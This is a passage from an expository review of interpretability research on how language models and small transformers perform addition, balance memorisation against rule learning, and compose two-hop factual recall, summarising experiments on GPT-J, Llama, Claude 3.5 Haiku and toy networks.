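### Helices and parallel paths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found just such regular patterns. They studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, two of the models in Nikankin and colleagues' study, together with Llama 3.1 8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In all three, the vector for a number fits a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods:

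helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The researchers fitted a matrix *C* to the model's internal states, and this matrix maps the nine quantities into the residual stream. A full turn of the period-10 circle covers ten consecutive numbers, so a number's angle on that circle gives its last digit. The period-2 circle separates odd from even numbers, while the line and the period-100 circle carry information about the number's size.

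Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to check that GPT-J relies on this structure. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's state with the point on the fitted helix for the right number. At the best layer, the correct answer's logit rose by 7.21. Copying the whole state raised it by 8.34, and copying the nine directions along which the states varied most raised it by only 6.13. As a control, they fitted a helix to numbers in a random order, and that helix had no causal effect.

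They propose that GPT-J then uses a version of the Clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. This division fits the behavior of the MLP neurons, which mainly respond to the separate numbers in layers 14 to 18 and to the sum in layers 19 to 27.

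Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication that combines the two helices, although they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities. They also found that the sum's helix matters less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they say the Clock may be one of several methods working together. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of what GPT-J uses than the nine directions of greatest variation did.

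Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to combine methods. In a study published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graphs show how much each feature, a pattern of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, raises or lowers the activity of others on a particular prompt. One path adds approximate values to get about 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

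The estimate can be off by up to four and still pick out the right sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The last-digit path needs at most a 100-entry table, and neither path has to carry a one. This is consistent with Sutter and colleagues finding no carry variable that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition, although Llama may not work like Claude.

The three findings conflict less than their names suggest. Suppose a neuron's activity rises and falls with period 10 and peaks whenever the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the period-10 circle. Both descriptions fit, and such a neuron could also be part of the last-digit path in Claude. Likewise, the line and the period-100 circle could support heuristics about the answer's range or a path that estimates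 the total.

Researchers still disagree about how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that one general calculation rotates the helix for any pair, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that many neurons each handle their own group of pairs. The combined output of those neurons might still form a helix, so finding one before and after the calculation does not show which account is right. A better test would change only the period-10 part of one number's state. With a general calculation, the last digit of the answer should change correctly for nearly all pairs, whereas separate heuristics should succeed for some groups of pairs and fail for others. The evidence is currently stronger for an organised representation of numbers than for a single algorithm that acts on it.

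### A rule and memorised answers in one network

Some tasks require a network to generalise and memorise at once. English speakers can form "jumped" by a rule, but they have to memorise "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified version of this problem, in which some training labels follow a rule and the others are random. It shows mathematically that a model with enough spare capacity can do well on both. However, the penalty on large parameters that works best for new cases can weaken memory for the random labels. Only some model designs do best on both at the same penalty strength.

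In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to separate a rule from memorised answers inside a trained network. They used two-layer networks that add modulo 113 and gave some training pairs random wrong answers, which the networks could only memorise. In the hardest case, 80% of the training answers were wrong (about 5,100 out of 6,400).

For each neuron, Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in its weights. Even with 80% wrong answers, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs, while the removed parts mainly reproduced the wrong answers. The original network had learned the rule, but the memorised errors hid it. The filter works only if the waves in each neuron's input and output weights line up correctly, which Liu and Lu confirmed, so it did not create the rule by itself.

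Wang and colleagues' theory helps explain how the rule survived. Random errors favour no particular pattern, so on average they weaken the training signal for the rule without changing its direction. The theory also explains why networks in Liu and Lu's experiments initially fit the wrong answers faster than the right ones. For a given *a*, every *b* has a different correct sum, but random answers sometimes repeat. A network can learn to associate *a* with a repeated answer before it learns to combine *a* with *b*.

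Liu and Lu also tried to sort whole neurons into one group for the rule and another for memory. They ranked neurons by how regular their weights were, or by how much each could affect the output, and kept the highest-ranked ones. This improved accuracy on unseen pairs, but far less than filtering frequencies did. The two functions share many neurons, so removing a neuron that helps to store exceptions may also damage the rule. Filtering avoids this problem only when researchers already know what form the rule takes, which they rarely do for a language model.

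Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for a general sign of memorisation that does not depend on knowing the rule. They trained a linear probe to distinguish passages that a model had memorised, such as the opening of a well-known software licence, from paraphrases that it had not. They then tested the probe on a passage left out of the probe's training, so that it could not succeed just by learning the words of particular passages.

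Their controls show how easily such a probe can mislead. It scored about 50% with shuffled labels, as expected, but about 70% in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in those of Mistral 7B when distinguishing two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorised. Rupa and Andy therefore counted only the gap between the probe's accuracy and this higher level, which averaged 19 percentage points across the layers of GPT-2 Medium and 30 across those of Mistral 7B. Even an untrained version of Pythia 70M showed an average gap of 19 points, compared with 32 after training. The untrained model's gap was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last. After training, the gap peaked at 64 points in the fourth layer.

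Removing the direction the probe used in that layer cut the gap there from 64 to 16 points. Yet the model could still recite the passages, and the probability of each token fell by no more than about 11% on average. The direction seems to mark memorised text without doing much to produce it. It also might not work for arithmetic, because reciting a long passage is very different from retrieving a single answer from a table.

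### Memorising and generalising from the prompt

The same question arises when a model learns from its prompt. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains. These are random processes in which the current state, one of ten here, determines the probabilities of the next. Depending on the number of chains and the length of training, the transformers used one of four strategies:

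| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which states follow which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state according to how common it is in the prompt | Find earlier occurrences of the current state and predict what followed them |
| Memorising | Use the frequencies to identify a training chain, then retrieve its stored probabilities | Use the pairs to identify a training chain, then retrieve its stored probabilities |

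The memorising strategies also work on new sequences, but only if the sequences come from chains used in training. Testing only on such sequences would make memorisation look like generalisation, so researchers also have to test on sequences from new chains.

Gibson and colleagues also removed connections one at a time and found that the strategies use different circuits. In the strategy that generalises better, the second attention layer works much like an induction head. In the corresponding memorising strategy, that layer gathers information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, and a later MLP layer uses the result to retrieve the stored probabilities.

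The networks memorised when there were few chains and generalised when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they generalised first and later switched to memorising, the reverse of the order in grokking. Further training therefore does not always replace a stored table with a rule.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The following table shows what to expect if a network uses only one method for an operation. If it mixes methods, as Claude does when it combines an estimate with a last-digit table, researchers should test each part separately. Geometry should count as evidence only alongside interventions, because the Clock and Pizza networks had the same circles but used different algorithms.

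| Test | General rule | Stored table | Set of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out combinations | High wherever the rule applies | At chance | Above chance, but uneven; high if the heuristics cover one another's gaps |
| Geometry | Inputs form a pattern that suits the operation, such as a circle for modular addition | No pattern related to the operation is necessary | Separate patterns for properties such as range, parity and last digit |
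| Ablation | Removing a shared part affects nearly all inputs | Removing an entry affects only its own input | Removing a heuristic mainly affects the inputs it covers, and others may compensate |
| Patching | Changing one input gives the correct new answer, even for a held-out combination | Changing one input gives the stored answer if the new combination has an entry, and an unpredictable answer otherwise | Changing one property, such as the last digit, changes the answer correctly only where the relevant heuristics work |

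## A complete example: a small network that looks up variables and adds them

The networks in the previous section that learned modular addition had only one operation to carry out. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, put a second operation in front of the addition and worked out how a small transformer performs both. A typical question in their task is

c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?

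The network has to look up the value of *b*, which is 17, and add 19 to get 36. The lookup is *f*, the addition is *g*, and 17 is the intermediate value. The task has 12 variables, and the sums are modulo 59. Each question assigns its own values to the variables, so the network cannot store the value of *b* in its parameters.

### The task and the network

Every question fills 16 token positions. The assignments have no equals signs, and the plus sign comes before the two operands (the items to be added), so the question above could become

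c 1 · b 17 · a 42 · · · · + b 19 =

The dots are padding tokens. Exoo and colleagues placed them at random, so the positions of the assignments varied, but the operands were always in the 14th and 15th positions. The sum could contain two variables, one variable or none. The network gives its answer at the final equals sign.

The transformer has two layers with one attention head each. Exoo and colleagues removed the MLP from the first layer because the task didn't need it, and they left out the usual rescaling steps. Information can move between positions only through the two heads, and the remaining MLP, which has 512 neurons, comes after both.

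Even this network could store a complete table of sums, which has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries. Exoo and colleagues therefore withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training, in every form. If they withheld 1 + 3, the network also never saw *c* + 3 when *c* was 1, or 1 + *c* when *c* was 3. They also kept certain variables out of the first position in the sum and certain variables out of the second. After training, the network correctly answered 99.4% of questions with withheld pairs and 99.6% of questions with variables in new positions.

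The first result rules out a stored table of sums, although the test may be easier than it looks. The paper's example of a withheld pair is 1 + 3, with no mention of 3 + 1. If the researchers withheld the two orders independently, about 70% of the withheld pairs appeared in training in reverse order. A table that ignored order could answer those but would fail on nearly all the rest, so it would score only about 70%.

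The second result rules out the possibility that the network stores a separate association for each variable in each place. It does not show that the network can do a new kind of calculation, because *b* + 14 and 14 + *b* are the same sum. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that a new combination of operations is a real test only if it relates inputs to outputs in a way that no training combination did. By that standard, putting variables in new places tests whether the network treats the two operands alike.

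### One question, layer by layer

Exoo and colleagues found these steps by examining where the heads attend and what their matrices do. For the question above, they are:

1. In layer 1, the head at each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and copies a mark of that variable. The vector at 17 now holds both the number 17 and the mark of *b*.
2. In the same layer, the head at the equals sign attends to the two operands. This brings in the mark of *b* and information about 19.
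3. In layer 2, the head at the equals sign looks for numbers whose mark matches the one it has just received. It attends to 17 because both carry the mark of *b*. It also attends to 19, which the question gives directly.
4. The head copies both numbers to the equals sign, and the MLP layer turns them into 36.

The first three steps are a variation on the induction head, but the number they find goes to the MLP layer for another operation instead of going straight into the prediction.

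The parameters show how the steps work. In layer 1, assigned numbers give variables much higher attention scores than other tokens, and the variables' scores generally rise towards the right. The head only has to score the immediately preceding token above the other positions where a variable could be, and the format rules out the position two tokens back. For layer 2, Exoo and colleagues calculated the attention score between every pair of variable marks. Each mark scored highest with itself, as step 3 requires.

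The head adds the two copied vectors together, which suits addition because the result doesn't need to record which number came first. A network that had to subtract would need to keep the two numbers distinct.

### Testing whether one module does all the adding

If this description is right, the vector that enters the MLP layer at the equals sign should be close to OV₂(17) + OV₂(19), where OV₂(*n*) is what the second head copies from a number *n*. Exoo and colleagues compared such sums with the actual vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was very close to 1, and much lower when they shuffled the operands. This makes it unlikely that the MLP layer relies on much else, such as the names of the variables or where the assignments were.

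They then compared questions that ask for the same sum in different forms. With *b* = 3, for example, *b* + 4 should produce almost the same vector as 3 + 4, and it did. Questions with different sums produced much less similar vectors. A network with one adding mechanism for numbers and another for variables would need some difference between the vectors for *b* + 4 and 3 + 4, because only the matrix that produces the logits follows the MLP layer.

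A small difference could still matter, so the most convincing test isolates the module. Exoo and colleagues calculated OV₂(*m*) + OV₂(*n*) for every pair of numbers, fed it straight into the MLP layer and read off the answer:

answer = highest-scoring entry of W_U MLP₂(OV₂(m) + OV₂(n))

where *W*_U is the matrix that produces the logits. This reduced network was right for 99.94% of the pairs, which is all but two of the 3,481. Its input contained no variables, no assignments and nothing from the first attention layer, so the adding module does not depend on any of them. Linear probes gave the same location for the addition: they could not predict the network's answer from the vector before the MLP layer, but they could afterwards. The activity entering the MLP neurons also had the wave pattern of the Fourier algorithm that other networks use for modular addition.

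The evidence for fetching is less direct, because it comes mainly from attention patterns and matrices. Attention patterns misled investigators in some of Xu's tests, but those models had many heads and alternative routes. In this network, the assigned number can reach the equals sign only through one of two heads. Replacing the mark of *b* at the equals sign with the mark of *c* would be a useful further test. If the account is right, the answer should change from 36 to 1 + 19 = 20.

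### The order in which the parts formed

Exoo and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved during training, and found three phases:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| Up to about 5,000 | The MLP layer learned to add, and the network answered questions without variables almost perfectly. Marks of the variables began to appear at the assigned numbers. |
| 5,300 to 5,400 | The equals sign began to attend to both operands, and matching marks began to attract each other. Accuracy on questions with variables jumped. |
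| 14,500 to 16,000 | Accuracy on variables in withheld places caught up with the rest. |

Just before the first jump in accuracy, in questions with one variable, the equals sign attended only to the operand that was already a number. The network could add, but it could not fetch the variable's value. The jump therefore came from connecting a new fetching mechanism to an existing adding module.

The later improvement came mostly from one variable in one withheld place. At step 14,500, the network failed on every two-variable question with that variable there. The equals sign attended too weakly to the variable in layer 1, so it did not receive enough of the mark to find the right number in layer 2. As attention in layer 1 increased, attention to the right number in layer 2 and accuracy also increased. Training never included these questions, so the network must have improved on them as a by-product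 of training on others. An investigator who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could not handle variables in new places.

The paper uses a mathematical argument to suggest why learning to add first helps. It considers an idealised network that already adds and marks the assigned numbers, but whose second head attends mostly to numbers among the operands. The head gives the assigned number a little attention, and giving it more raises the score of the right answer because the adding module can use that number. The number and its place vary from question to question, but its mark always matches the one at the equals sign. A single training step on questions with one variable therefore mainly strengthens attention between matching marks.

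The proof assumes far more numbers and token positions than variables. The trained network had 59 numbers but only 16 positions for 12 variables, so the theorem explains the tendency but does not strictly apply to this network.

In separate runs of 30,000 steps, networks had to train on about a quarter of the 3,481 pairs to add the others correctly. They also needed about one question with two variables for every five without any. With fewer, they did not learn to answer two-variable questions reliably, even though they could have learned to add from the other questions. Longer training might lower both thresholds.

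### How far the example extends

Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in one trained network. A second run showed the same jumps in accuracy at different times, with a different variable causing the late delay. This suggests that the order of learning is not an accident of one run, but the circuit itself has been tested less across runs. The simplified architecture also makes a tidy result more likely, since a standard transformer has an MLP in every layer and many heads that can share a task. The first head's attention to the operands depends partly on their fixed positions, so the network would probably fail if they moved.

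The network also always performs the same two operations in the same order. Pruthi and colleagues gave small transformers a harder problem. They used six random tables, each replacing every letter with another, and trained the models on some sequences of two to six tables. Models trained only on the final outputs scored 0% on new sequences, even those with just two tables. Models also trained on the intermediate outputs were nearly perfect. So a network that learns to compose two operations on new inputs may still be unable to apply known operations in a new sequence.

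The parts of a task don't always form in such a helpful order. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The models learned the highest digit of the answer first and the lowest last, although carrying goes from the lowest digit to the highest. In a sorting task, they learned to compare several digits at once, and these partly learned skills interfered with each other. A typical error mixed the digits of two inputs, which could turn 9312 and 4661 into 9311 and 4662.

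Large models may nevertheless reuse an adding module. *A geometric calculator*, a case study by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B seems to use one for several tasks, including counting months.

### A related circuit that has to keep track of order

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced a circuit that also works by matching marks, in a task where order matters. Each prompt defines some symbols as colours and demonstrates one or more functions:

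A = red, B = blue, D = pink, B S D = pink blue pink

The function S outputs the colour of its second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the right answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The model has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers with eight attention heads per layer. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model correctly answered 94% of 2,000 held-out prompts, whose combinations of definitions had not occurred in training.

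Tang and colleagues describe the circuit in three stages:

1. Unbind: heads in the encoder mark each colour in the demonstration with the place of its symbol. Pink comes from D, the third token in "B S D", and blue comes from B, the first. The output pattern becomes third, first, third.
2. Rebind: other heads mark the colours in the definitions with the places of their symbols in the question. In "A S B", red is now first and blue is third.
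3. Produce: the decoder goes through the output pattern. At each step, it finds the colour with the matching place and writes it, producing blue, red and blue.

The matching in the last stage resembles the second layer of Exoo and colleagues' network, but it matches by place instead of by variable name. In *Assign and Add*, the MLP layer contains a fixed method for addition, whereas here the prompt supplies the function and the heads follow its pattern without a stored version of it. Linear probes identified the function no better than chance from any of the states Tang and colleagues tested.

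They checked the account by swapping the place information of A and B near the start of the rebinding path. As they had predicted, the main output head then attended to blue when the decoder should have attended to red. Random shuffles did not have this effect. However, the swap lowered accuracy only from 94% to 76%. Other heads do similar work, and removing any single head made little difference, so full control of the output would require changing several paths together.

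A second model, with three layers in each half and four heads per layer, developed a similar circuit and reached 96% on longer problems. The method is still narrow, because the circuit always treats the second token as the function. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", performance fell to chance.

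## Tracing the intermediate step when a model chains facts

The network in *Assign and Add* fetched a number from the prompt and then added to it. A language model that completes "the capital of the state that contains Dallas is" has to supply two facts from its parameters, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each fact a hop. Texas is the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second.

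A full test of whether a model composes the two facts has four parts:

1. Ask for each fact separately. If the model fails on one of them but still answers the combined question, it is probably using a shortcut.
2. Look for Texas inside the model while it answers the combined question, with the logit lens, Patchscopes or a similar tool.
3. Replace the model's representation of Texas with that of another state, such as California.
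4. Check the answer. A model that composes should now name Sacramento, while a model that relies on a stored link between Dallas and Austin should still answer Austin.

In the early study *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues used Patchscopes to follow both hops and found that models resolve them in different layers and at different token positions. Copying internal states from later layers back into earlier ones, a method they call back-patching, corrected some of the failures. It seems that the model sometimes finds the bridge entity only after the layers that could have used it.

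### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues ran the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the replacement step. They first built a substitute for the model that has 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than neurons, in place of the MLP layers. They then drew an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt and grouped features with related meanings.

In this graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then activate features that promote the word "Austin".

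The substitute reproduces Claude imperfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When they directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

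Researchers took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones in their place, Claude answered "Sacramento". Replacements that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that they fit less naturally into this part of the model.

This is good evidence that Claude uses Texas as an intermediate value, alongside the shortcut that also contributes to its normal answer. The experiment is less informative about the second hop. Claude might retrieve the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it might add up two heuristics, one for places in Texas and one for capitals, and the swap would give Sacramento in both cases.

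Lindsey and colleagues also chose the Dallas prompt from among their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that two-step recall happens but not how often.

### Knowing both facts without combining them

A model can answer both single questions correctly and still get the combined one wrong. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) documented this in OpenAI's GPT-3 models and called it the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it gets every separate step right.

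In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models on 18 tasks. Many of the tasks chain facts, such as going from a song to its artist and then to the artist's birth year. Others involve translating a word's opposite into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contains ten examples that show only the input and the final output, followed by a new input. For instance, after ten songs paired with their artists' birth years, the model should answer "Heartbreak Hotel" with 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born.

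Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations whose steps it could do separately, depending on the task. The next table shows the gap in other models, averaged over four of the tasks.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
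| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap did not shrink from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the 405-billion-parameter version tuned to follow instructions.

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models and could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before they answered. A model that has written down the bridge entity can read it back as text, which turns the combined question into two single-fact questions. The smaller gaps for these two models therefore don't show that they are better at composing internally.

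Some of the gap probably comes from the prompts. A model given only ten pairs of numbers has to infer that the task is to add 100 and double before it can do either. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added the instruction "Add 100, multiply by 2" and similar ones for the other tasks, the gap shrank faster as models grew. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters came much closer to closing it, but a clear gap remained in most models.

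### Stepwise and direct answers

Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the combinations that the 3-billion-parameter Llama got right. They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded how highly the bridge entity ranked among all possible tokens. Their score is one divided by the rank, so a bridge entity scores 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth.

On some tasks, the intermediate answer appeared before the final one, as expected. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the English word "authentic" became prominent in the middle layers and "auténtico" later. When it had to go from a film to the year of its director's birth, no trace of the director appeared before the year. The traces could differ even between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling.

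In 82% of individual answers, the bridge entity either never reached the top ten in any layer (a best score below 0.1) or came first or second in at least one layer (a best score of at least 0.5). Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model has two ways of answering, a stepwise one that computes the intermediate value and a direct one that does not.

Failing to detect a bridge entity is weaker evidence than detecting one, because Khandelwal and Pavlick tracked only the first token of each entity, and "Martin" could refer to many people besides Martin Scorsese. They found similar patterns when they repeated the analysis with a Patchscope, but they again decoded only one token. Some answers that seem direct may therefore depend on a director whom neither method could detect.

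For the stepwise answers, the researchers tested whether the model uses the intermediate value they had decoded. They paired tasks that share a first step, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish and into German. They saved the internal state from the German task where the opposite was most visible, then copied it into a Spanish task that started with a different word. If the German task starts with "excessive" and the Spanish task with "bogus", a model that composes the two steps should give the Spanish for "insufficient".

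The original answer's score fell by 0.95, while the predicted answer's score rose by 0.20 and the score of the German word for "insufficient" rose by 0.24. The bridge entity clearly affected the output, but the copied state also carried either the finished German word or the information that the task was to translate into German. The effects were smaller in tasks about products and companies, though still larger for answers that seemed to be reached in steps than for those that seemed to be reached directly. In the arithmetic pair, the swap mainly transferred the other task's finished answer, so it is weak evidence that the model computes an intermediate sum.

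Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for a reason why some tasks leave a trace and others don't. They asked how well a single shift *t* could take every input of a task straight to its output:

embedding(x) + t ≈ unembedding(g(f(x)))

The embedding is the model's starting vector for *x*, and the unembedding is the part of the final matrix that scores the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted *t* on 100 examples of each task and measured how close it came on the rest. Tasks with a better fit showed weaker traces of a bridge entity. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers, the fit explained 65% of the variation in these traces (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar figures, but when the researchers measured the traces with a Patchscope instead of the logit lens, the figure was only 30%.

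They suggest that a model performs a combination as a single operation when training has given the combination a simple shape of this kind, and proceeds step by step when it has not. Part of the correlation may have a less interesting explanation. All the answers to the film task are years, so a shift towards years in general might come close to every answer without distinguishing 1942 from 1971. The model would still need information about the particular film to get the right year.

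How a model processed a task had little to do with its accuracy. Traces of the bridge entity explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, so direct processing can work well on familiar inputs. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect direct processing to work less well on new combinations, but they did not test this.

### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model works through a chain of facts in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the entities that depend on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this order can break down in longer chains. The study used questions with two to four hops. A four-hop question might ask for the continent of the country that contains the birthplace of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. The chain leads through John Boyne, Dublin and Ireland to Europe.

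They kept the questions that a model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable at the last token of the subject (here the book's title) and of the question. The table compares the first bridge entity at the subject with the final answer at the end of the question.

| Model and question | First bridge entity readable at layer | Answer readable at layer |
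|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer in both models. In four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B reversed the order, with the answer readable more than a layer before the first bridge entity. GPT-J kept the expected order in four-hop questions, but that result is based on only 42 correctly answered questions, compared with 275 for Llama. Patchscopes descriptions of early layers are noisy and can mention the right entity by accident. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two filters for unreliable descriptions, and the reversal in Llama remained.

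Some researchers argue that early MLP layers recall many facts loosely related to the question at once, including some from late in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer from these facts. If so, the model doesn't work through the question one hop at a time, and a sequence such as Texas followed by Austin would be the most common path through the recalled facts rather than a fixed procedure.

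An answer that is readable early may have no effect on the final output. The word "continent" leaves very few possible answers, so "Europe" could appear as a guess before the model has used the book. The model might then work through Boyne, Dublin and Ireland at other token positions and reach Europe independently. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so an early guess at the last token cannot affect that work.

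Liu and colleagues tested how much the early states matter. They ran each question with random noise added to the subject, saved the damaged activations, inserted them one at a time into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to early layers at the end of the question did more harm than damage at the subject, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, damage to early layers at the end of the question did much less harm than damage at the subject.

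The two findings therefore don't match. In Llama, the answer appears before the first bridge entity, but the early states at the end of the question have little effect. Those states matter more in GPT-J, where the answer appears after the bridge entity. Damaging the activations also removes everything they contained about the subject, so the test cannot show that an early copy of the answer was what mattered. A more specific test would replace an early "Europe" with "Asia" and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

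The experiments show that the order in which entities become readable is a poor guide to the order of computation, even in two-hop questions where the order looks right.

### Why the second fact can be out of reach

Khandelwal and Pavlick found the bridge entity inside Llama on many of the questions it got wrong, so a model can complete the first hop and fail on the second. The reason is easier to find when researchers control the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on made-up facts and chains and identified a circuit in it for two-hop questions.

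Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same approach to study the failures. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave every entity 20 random facts, such as "entity 0, relation 0, entity 1". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts (the "chained" facts). The model learned the other 2,000 (the "isolated" facts) but never saw them as part of a chain.

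The model soon answered the training questions almost perfectly. After much more training, it also answered new combinations of chained facts, another case of grokking. The 95% of facts form roughly 720,000 possible chains and training covered fewer than 40% of them, so a stored table of chains cannot explain the correct answers to new combinations. Later still, the model improved on questions that began with an isolated fact and ended with a chained one. It never learned to answer questions that ended with an isolated fact, although it could recall every such fact when asked directly.

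If a model stored "the capital of Texas is Austin" as an isolated fact, it could name the capital of Texas and the state that contains Dallas, but not the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the model connects the two hops. By layer 5, the bridge entity was prominent at the position of the first relation. In the layers above, the answer began to appear at the position of the second relation. This suggests that the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers use it.

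Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way regardless of which fact it comes from. If so, "the state containing Dallas" and "the state containing Houston" should produce the same internal representation of Texas. They took a two-hop question and replaced the layer-5 internal state that held the bridge entity with the one for the same entity from a different fact. Patching is usually expected to change the model's answer, but here the answer should stay the same.

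In one control, replacing the state with random noise made the answer worse, so the answer depended on this position. In another, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so that the right answer could not already be present there.

Early in training, the swaps usually failed. Swaps with replacements from chained facts began to succeed at about the time the model learned to answer new combinations of chained facts. Swaps with replacements from isolated facts began to succeed later, as the model improved on questions that start with an isolated fact. This supports the view that the model generalises once different routes to an entity lead to the same representation, although the timing alone doesn't prove that one causes the other.

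A consistent bridge entity is still not enough, because the upper layers must also be able to retrieve the second fact from it. When the model learns a single fact such as "the capital of Texas is Austin", the lower layers have already retrieved Austin by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn it into an output, so learning the fact this way doesn't train them to get from Texas to Austin. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Texas, and the upper layers have to retrieve the capital. They can do this only for facts that the model was trained to use in a chain.

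Zhang and colleagues looked for this difference by fitting a linear map from the state at layer 5 to the state at the final layer. For single facts, the map was almost perfect, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into an output. For two-hop questions, it fitted much worse, which suggests that the upper layers were still computing the answer.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues took a normally trained model and continued training only its upper layers on the isolated facts. Instead of the usual tokens, these layers received internal states for the entity and the relation, as they would appear midway through a chain. The additional training contained no two-hop questions, yet accuracy rose substantially on the two-hop questions that the model had previously failed. It had failed them because the second fact was missing from the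 upper layers, where it was needed.

An ordinary transformer may therefore have to learn the same fact twice, once in layers that can answer a direct question and again in later layers that can use it as a second hop. This might explain part of the compositionality gap in large language models. If so, they should fail most often when the second fact rarely appears in their training text as a step towards something else. However, web text is much more varied than the artificial training set. Liu and colleagues also attribute failures in GPT-J and Llama partly to weak recall of later facts and partly to deeper attention layers that don't make the answer stand out.

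### Running the same layers twice

A model would need only one copy of a fact if it could send the bridge entity back through the layers that already hold the fact. Back-patching is a manual way to do this, while a looped transformer is designed to do it by passing its internal states through the same layers more than once.

Zhang and colleagues turned their eight-layer model into a looped one by giving the top four layers the same parameters as the bottom four. On the first pass, these layers can find Texas. On the second, they receive Texas as if it had been part of the input and can apply what they have learned about its capital.

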